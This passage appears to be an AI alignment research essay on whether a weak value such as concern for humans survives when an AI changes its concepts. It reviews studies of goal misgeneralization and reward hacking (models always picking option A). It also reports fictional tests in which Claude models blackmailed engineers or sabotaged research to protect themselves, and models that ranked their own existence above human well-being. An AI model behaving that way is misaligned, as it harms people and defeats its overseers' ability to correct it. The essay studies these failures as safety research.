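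The new model is also only guaranteed to contain enough information to calculate the old variable, and the calculation could be very difficult. If Bob's latent variable is a complete record of every molecule in the first portion of gas, temperature can be calculated from it, but nothing in his model is labelled as temperature. Wentworth and Lorell have an intuition, which they do not prove, that a system with limited capacity to pass information along should tend to represent a natural latent directly, because it is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations. If they are wrong, an AI with a weak concern for humans might have all the information it needed and never do the calculation.

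### Whether separate networks form the same concepts

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which states that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on the same model of reality, whatever type of data they learned from. The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each picture, the researchers found its ten nearest neighbours according to the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the language model, then counted how many were the same. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely.

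But the agreement was quite low and depended on the small number of pictures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and found that 13.5 percent of neighbours matched, where chance would give about 1 percent. With 15 million pictures and captions to draw neighbours from, only 0.8 percent matched. In a collection that large, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Agreement stayed stable as the collection grew if the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbours. They concluded that the two types of model share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. The trend also weakened when they tested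 55 language models. Among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with closer agreement with vision models.

An AI and its successor would probably be more alike than a vision model and a language model. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data still shared 35 to 62 percent of their neighbours in the largest collections. Six language models from different families also largely agreed on how similar members of a category were to each other, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

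Other researchers disagree about what converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, noticed that larger networks can look more similar even when they have nothing in common. Some similarity measures rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, which tends to give networks with more layers higher scores. For 204 pairs of models, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured the similarity again, and counted only the similarity above the shuffled scores. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a common measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which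 things are close to each other, but not on the overall layout.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two questions. Shared neighbours depend on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are. The researchers therefore linked all 1,024 items in each model with the shortest possible network of connections and counted the connections that two models shared. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain, and more capable models generally agreed more, so this convergence didn't seem to be only local. But when the distances also had to match, agreement fell to 35 percent of its original level under a fairly loose standard and to less than 6 percent under a stricter one.

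In the latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies reached different conclusions partly because their tests differed in strength. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of those that two models shared, so You's test mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test. Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers, so they regard convergence of the overall layout as an open question.

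Some researchers have tried to translate one network's representations directly into another's. Koepke and colleagues mention that Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 without any matched examples. The method relied on *cycle consistency*, the requirement that translating something into the other network's terms and back should return the original. De Blanc's pair of maps also aimed at this. Gupta and colleagues found in 2026 that an orthogonal map, essentially a rotation, could connect separately trained models of pictures and text. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings, in some cases sets of pictures with only 100 categories, and don't scale to realistic data.

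None of these tests covered the concept of a human specifically. They do suggest that a new network would have a category close to "human", since networks share broad categories most reliably. Networks differ more on finer distinctions, such as which of two lives is going better. This fits what the theorem suggests about kinds and welfare.

The networks also all learned from pictures and text that people had made, mostly from the internet, and much of that is about people. Some of the similarity may not come from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained networks with random settings scored 0.86 on CKA when compared with each other, while trained networks scored 0.61. An AI that had moved on to learning from its own experiments, in places without people, would be a much harder test.

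### Models that do better than people

Convergence between networks of ordinary ability might not continue once they surpass humans, because the best concepts for a task may not be human ones. The clearest evidence is about vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of networks that recognize objects in photographs with recordings from monkeys' brains. At first, more accurate networks were also better at predicting how the monkeys' neurons would respond. On one benchmark, this trend reversed above about 70 percent accuracy. A 2023 network that outperformed people at recognizing objects predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

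The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that showed what the object was, and compared these with the parts that influenced the networks. A network of middling accuracy matched people's markings most closely. More accurate networks relied increasingly on features such as background textures and even watermarks.

But these networks still recognized the same objects, as well as people or better, and only their way of recognizing them changed. An AI could similarly pick out humans almost perfectly by features that no person would think of. Its concept would agree with ours on nearly everyone alive today but might differ on emulations or edited humans, which were not in its training data. Linsley and colleagues reduced the divergence by training networks to use the features that people had marked, so it isn't inevitable, but an AI redesigning itself would need a reason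 to do the same.

Chess gives a more hopeful example. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Researchers nevertheless found human-like chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later searched the network for concepts that human games did not contain. They turned these into puzzles for four leading grandmasters, who got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. So AlphaZero had gone beyond human concepts without discarding all of them, and experts could learn some of the new ones. Chess may make this unusually easy because its rules define the pieces, whereas an AI's observations don't come with a rule that defines a person.

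*CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of AI systems with people, found no sign that superhuman models are less human-like, but it hardly tested the question because only 11 of its 258 psychology experiments reported how accurate people were. In those 11, people averaged 79 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also compared only answers, not the concepts behind them. Nobody seems to have followed a concept through repeated redesigns of a system that was already better than people at understanding the world.

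### Attaching the value to the new concept

Even if the new model contains a concept of a human, the AI's concern must still attach to that concept. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a post by Wentworth, makes a similar point about an AI learning human values. Such an AI has to connect its own goals to the concepts that people use, and keeping track of "quoted human concepts" isn't enough.

Usama and Chang's experiments offer a rough analogy for how information can be readable in a network without having much influence on what the network does. They gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families and trained a simple classifier to tell, from one model's internal states, whether that model would answer correctly. Applied to a different model, the classifier was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for always guessing the more common result, so the models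 had a little information about their own correctness in common. When Usama and Chang deleted the part of the internal states that the classifier relied on, only between 1.5 and 5.5 percent of the answers changed, which suggests that the models hardly used this information. The effect is small, though, and the models may have stored the same information elsewhere.

A method for carrying a value across along with its concept can be adapted from Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They were working on a different problem, in which people judge an AI's behaviour and are sometimes wrong about what it did. In an early experiment, for example, evaluators rewarded a robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. Lang and Forré describe a person's ontology as a list of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball".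 Each possible course of events ξ has every feature ω to some degree, λ(ξ, ω), and the person likes each feature by some amount R(ω). The total value is the sum over features:

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) × R(ω)

They show that a model with different features can represent everything the person might value if a *linear* translation turns its features into the person's and fits what the person believes about their observations. In a linear translation, each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the model's. They note that researchers already use linear maps of this sort, called sparse autoencoders, to turn a language model's internal states into features people can interpret. They propose building such a model from an existing AI system but haven't tried it.

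This also applies to an AI that changes its own ontology, with its old ontology taking the person's place. If the old features have values R and a matrix M turns the new features into the old ones, then the new features have values MᵀR, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The AI can calculate these values in one step. If its concern for humans had a trillionth of the total weight, that weight carries over unchanged, as it does with de Blanc's map.

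The hard part is finding the right M. Take an invented case in which the old ontology counts persons, p, and the new one counts living human organisms, o, and human minds, m. Until now every person has been one organism with one mind, so p, o and m have always been equal. Any translation of the form

p = a × o + (1 − a) × m

therefore fits all the AI's experience perfectly. If a is 1, only bodies count. If a is 0, an emulation counts as much as a living person, and if a is one half, it counts half as much. Lang and Forré prove that this type of ambiguity disappears when the observations cover, in a linear sense, all the combinations of features that are possible. The AI's observations here don't, because it has never come across a mind without a body.

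There may also be no linear translation. Suppose the old concept required both a body and a mind, so that neither emulations nor mindless bodies counted. A linear translation would then have to give o and m weights of zero, and ordinary people would not count either. To avoid this, the AI's new model would also need a feature for the number of organisms that have minds. A good model of people as they are now would probably include that feature, but a model of a world without living people might not.

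The AI might avoid some of this trouble if its values had never been about the basic contents of the world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against a view it calls reductive utility, on which a utility function assigns a number to each complete possible universe, as described by the best available physics. On that view, every advance in physics takes away the function's inputs, as the prankster did to Dai's robot. An agent could instead have preferences directly about high-level events, such as people being alive and well next year. It wouldn't need to know which arrangements of quantum fields make up that event, as long as it could recognize the event and judge how its actions affect the probability.

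The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory of this kind. Its main rule is that the value of an event is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both happen, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

An agent that follows this rule can learn new physics without losing its preferences, as long as its new model still contains the events it cares about.

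The rule does much less to settle what those events include. Suppose the AI gives "humanity survives" a value of 1 and has always thought that, if humanity survived, there was a one-in-a-million chance it would do so as emulations. If emulations are worth as much as living people, then living people are worth 1. If emulations are worth nothing, living people are worth 1.000001. Both assignments obey the rule, and they differ by only a millionth in the value they give living people. The AI could therefore have had a coherent preference for humanity's survival all along and, on learning how to emulate everyone, find almost no basis in that preference for deciding whether to do it.

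## How learned goals and values fare in present AI systems

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI's weak concern for something survives a change in the AI's concepts. In the nearest experiments, researchers instead move an object that an AI has learned to seek, put a trained model in an unfamiliar situation, or train it further. These experiments also involve strong goals that training rewarded directly and often.

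### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play a game using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The game generates a new level each time, with enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and kept running to the right. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

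An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin and would run past it.

During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't determine which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour whichever goal is simpler for the network or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their experiments, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape,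 so the preference must have come from the network or the training method. Similarly, if an AI had only ever met human minds in human bodies, whether its concern for humans extended to emulations might depend on a tendency that nobody chose and that had never affected its behaviour before.

The coin agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated how much reward to expect from each situation, and they did not share even a wrong goal. The estimates were highest for positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going in all 114 cases, although following its estimates would have meant stopping there or coming back. If an AI's concern for humans were split like this, what the AI translated into a new ontology would depend on which part it examined.

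A few unusual cases in training can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze where the target was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

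*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to focus training on such cases. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result, and the method tries to minimize the agent's largest expected regret. Rare levels where the coin is not at the end then matter a great deal, because an agent with the wrong goal does badly on them. The method reduced goal misgeneralization but did not prevent it in every case. It also needs cases that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, and developers can't yet give an AI emulated people to deal with, only stories about them.

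The coin agent represented the game in the same way throughout, so one could argue that it never valued the coin and had no such value to lose. That makes the experiment better evidence about what an AI learns to care about than about whether it would translate that concern well into new concepts.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced a similar failure in language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded the models for correct answers. The correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn full reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

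Many of the models had learned to choose A. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the questions right, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67 percent right. Larger Qwen2.5 models were mostly unaffected, but size alone didn't prevent the problem, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent.

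Some models could still solve the problems but stopped using that ability. An AI judge found that on 66 percent of questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model selected a wrong one. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19 percent. Researchers could therefore miss an AI's loss of concern for people if they tested only whether it still knew what people were and what they wanted.

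The habit also affected a moral question, in which Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between honest work and something harmful. The most susceptible model chose the harmful option in 84 percent of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. The researchers do not treat this single question as evidence about the model's values in general, but it shows that the order of the options can make a model appear to have a terrible preference or a good one.

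When training leaves a model's goal ambiguous, documents it read beforehand can determine which goal it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The preferences were consistent with a liking for either affordable things or American things. Before this training, one copy had read invented documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other had read documents that explained them by American values. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second gave more pro-American answers about economics and culture. Both effects were weaker in models that had read the documents but had not been trained on the cheese conversations.

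This is fairly good news for anyone worried about substitutes. Developers could presumably write documents explaining that an AI should be kind to people for their own sake, and not for their approval or for a record of them. But the result has only been shown for readings that the model could already express in its concepts. If the right distinction only became available after the AI's ontology changed, the documents would have no existing reading to point to.

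### How far a trained value reaches

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how widely alignment training carries over in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, usually to protect itself or its goals. Claude 4's safety training had been mostly ordinary conversations, and the researchers think it misbehaved in these tests because that training hadn't covered situations where it could act on its own.

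Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the AI always ended up behaving well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the figure fell to about 3 percent. The most efficient training used examples quite different from the test. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, so the AI had nothing at stake and no action to take. Training on a small set of these conversations matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

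In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Neither the documents nor the stories were written for the tests.

Wide generalization of this sort would help an AI translate a concern faithfully into new concepts. If Claude's reluctance to harm people carries over from giving advice to running a company's email, it probably depends on something the two situations share, such as the harm itself. The concern could then still apply under a new ontology, provided that ontology could describe the harm. If the reluctance depended on the format of a conversation or a familiar type of test question, a much smaller change than an ontological shift would be enough to remove it.

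But a concern can also generalize too widely to benefit the people it started with, as with the imagined AI that builds a paradise for nematodes. Wide generalization makes a concern less likely to end up applying to nothing, but it doesn't ensure that the concern still applies to living people.

The evidence on how widely Claude's values generalize is mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the effects were narrow for some training data and wide for other data. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training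 used the newer methods.

Some of Claude's good behaviour also seems to depend on its idea of who it is. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. An AI that redesigned itself might well stop thinking of itself as the character it was trained to be. It could then lose its concern for humans because its concept of itself had changed, even if its concept of a human stayed the same.

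Bad behaviour can generalize widely too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave in many unrelated ways. A small amount of later training on another subject might therefore damage an AI's concern for humans, even if the training examples never mentioned that concern.

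### What further training keeps

An AI that improves itself will keep learning after it has acquired its values. The most encouraging result on this comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained three versions of a small Claude model on constitutional documents before some final conversational training, and a fourth version without the documents. All four then went through more reinforcement learning. The three models trained on the documents kept their advantage, and the best of them improved further. However, the researchers chose tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the new training reinforced what the earlier training had taught. An AI with a slight concern for humans would more often go through training unrelated to that concern.

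Bad values can also persist through further training. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with the correct answers in random positions. Some recovered almost completely. Others still showed the old habit on questions from different subjects, and two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still chose A about 84 percent of the time. So a model can appear to have lost a goal on the material used for retraining but still act on it elsewhere.

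Results are worse when models learn from their own output or experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared language models before and after they trained on data they had produced themselves. Safety declined in all of them, and the losses grew as training continued. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studied agents that adjust their strategies from experience. Agents that started out aligned moved towards unaligned behaviour when breaking the rules was repeatedly rewarded, and agents in groups also picked up bad strategies from one another.

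These studies measured the models' behavior, so they can't show whether a model's concepts had changed or only its willingness to act on them. *SEABench* (2026) notes that updating a model's parameters alters its internal representations and may have unintended side effects. Its tests keep the parameters fixed and let agents change in other ways over long periods, to trace failures more reliably to self-improvement. This suits its purpose but excludes the kind of change most like an ontological shift.

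*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) explains more exactly how further training could eliminate something it never penalizes. The paper treats a model as a mixture of *policies*, or complete ways of behaving, each of which the model follows some fraction of the time. In the simplest experiment, a small language model answered half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 percent to zero.

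They also analysed an idealized version. Policy i has a share wᵢ of the mixture and earns an average reward rᵢ, and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Each share depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e raised to the power ηᵢ. Training changes the score at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Policies that earn less than the best ones gradually disappear. But the rate at which a policy's share grows also depends on its current share, wᵢ, so a common policy gains faster than a rare one that earns just as much. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio of the shares of two equally good policies keeps moving in favour of the one that started with the larger share.

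Suppose two policies earn full reward and start with shares of 40 and 10 percent, while a third earns nothing and starts with 50 percent. According to the equations, by the time training has reduced the third policy to 1 percent, the other two have shares of about 96 and 3 percent. If training continued forever, the policy that started at 10 percent would disappear completely, even though it always earned full reward.

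This suggests that weak values might not survive, but the comparison isn't exact. A policy with a small share of the mixture has full control, but only rarely. A slight concern for humans might instead have a small influence on every decision, as part of the policy that wins, and training would then preserve it along with the rest of that policy. The result applies best to an AI that mostly ignores people but occasionally acts as if it cared about them. The researchers also built their mixtures deliberately, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like these.

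An AI might also pass on its values by training a successor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do the alignment training of another model. For each of ten problems, such as deception and flattery, the agents proposed methods and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods reduced the problems substantially, and they worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. So an AI can already give a larger model properties that somebody has specified well enough to measure. People supplied the measurements in this study, but an AI with a slight concern for humans would need to devise its own test of whether its successor shared that concern, and it might not bother.

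Values can change between successive models from the same company. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations and measured how the values Claude expresses differ between models on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. Anthropic attributes such differences partly to slightly different approaches to character training, so they don't show what an AI would do if it designed its own successor and wanted to keep its values. The method could help check such a successor, although the values an AI expresses in conversation may not be the ones that guide it elsewhere.

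### Choosing between people and AIs

Researchers have tried to measure how much language models care about humans compared with AIs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made 23 models choose which they preferred from pairs of written outcomes, drawn from a set of 500. An outcome might be that the model receives a coffee mug or that AIs gain the right to own property. They asked about each pair ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

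They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ that allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with about 50 percent for a program that answered at random. More capable models were generally more consistent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples went in a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Simple classifiers could also read the utilities from the internal states of larger models.

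According to Mazeika and colleagues, some of the models they tested valued AIs like themselves above humans and put their own existence ahead of human well-being. If such preferences persisted in an AI that later widened its concept of a person to include AIs, humans would have to compete for its concern against AIs it valued more.

Choosing between two sentences is very different from deciding what happens to a planet. The forced-choice method makes a model answer even if it has never been disposed to bring about either outcome. Asking in both orders corrects for a habit of choosing option A, but it makes that habit look like indifference. If a model chose by habit in 90 percent of cases, it would pick an outcome it completely preferred only 55 percent of the time across the two orders. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90 percent suggests that habit didn't dominate its answers, though it may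 have dominated those of smaller models.

The method would also miss a weak value. If a concern for humans shifted the scaled difference in the formula by a hundredth, the model would choose the outcome that is better for people about 50.4 percent of the time, and distinguishing this from chance would take roughly 63,000 answers. A shift of a trillionth would require about 6 × 10²⁴ answers. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by offering options that score equally on the model's other values, so that only the weak value affects the choice.

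### Changing the representation on purpose

A more direct test would give an agent a strong value and a weak one, replace its ontology, and compare what happened to each. In a simulated world, the agent could earn a large reward for collecting ore and a small one for leaving animals unharmed. Researchers would train separate agents in which the small reward was a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the large one. They would also train agents with the rewards swapped, in case animals are harder to represent than ore.

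During training, every animal would have a body, move about and make a sound, so the agent would never see these features apart. The researchers would then replace the agent's world model with one that had learned the same world in smaller units, with no ready-made category for animals. The part of the agent that scores outcomes would no longer work with the model, and each agent would get a limited amount of computing to reconnect the two. Some agents would have to use one map for all their values, as in de Blanc's method, while others could divide the computing among their values according to how important each one was to them.

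To score the result, the researchers could compare how often the agent protected animals before and after the change with how often an agent that ignored animals would spare them by accident:

fidelity = (after − accidental) / (before − accidental)

A score of 1 means the value carried over completely, and 0 means none of it remained. The coin agent would score roughly 0.08, assuming that an agent that wanted the coin would always have reached it and that the baseline in *CoinRun* shows how often an indifferent agent gets it by accident. To separate the features, the researchers would also offer the agent choices between a living animal and a motionless body, a recording of the animal's sound, or a newly made copy.

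| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Both values score close to 1, however small the weak one is | A capable AI carries its values over intact |
| The weak value scores lower, and the gap grows as its reward shrinks | An AI translates weak values carelessly |
| The weak value does worse only when agents divide their own effort | A shared map protects weak values |
| Both score close to 1 with ordinary animals, but agents accept recordings or copies | The old value doesn't settle its own translation |

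The researchers should judge the agent by its choices and internal states more than by its written account of its reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a written account may leave out the reasons that determined a choice. The researchers would also need a control group that received the same amount of extra training but kept the old world model, since further training can weaken a value by itself.

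Such a test could cover weights down to perhaps a thousandth, which is still a billion times larger than a trillionth. If fidelity fell a little with each tenfold reduction, the researchers could cautiously extend the trend to smaller weights. But there may be a threshold below which a value plays no part in an agent's decisions, as Turner suspected when he wrote the story about diamonds. In that case, every agent in the experiment might be above the threshold, and every score might be misleadingly high.
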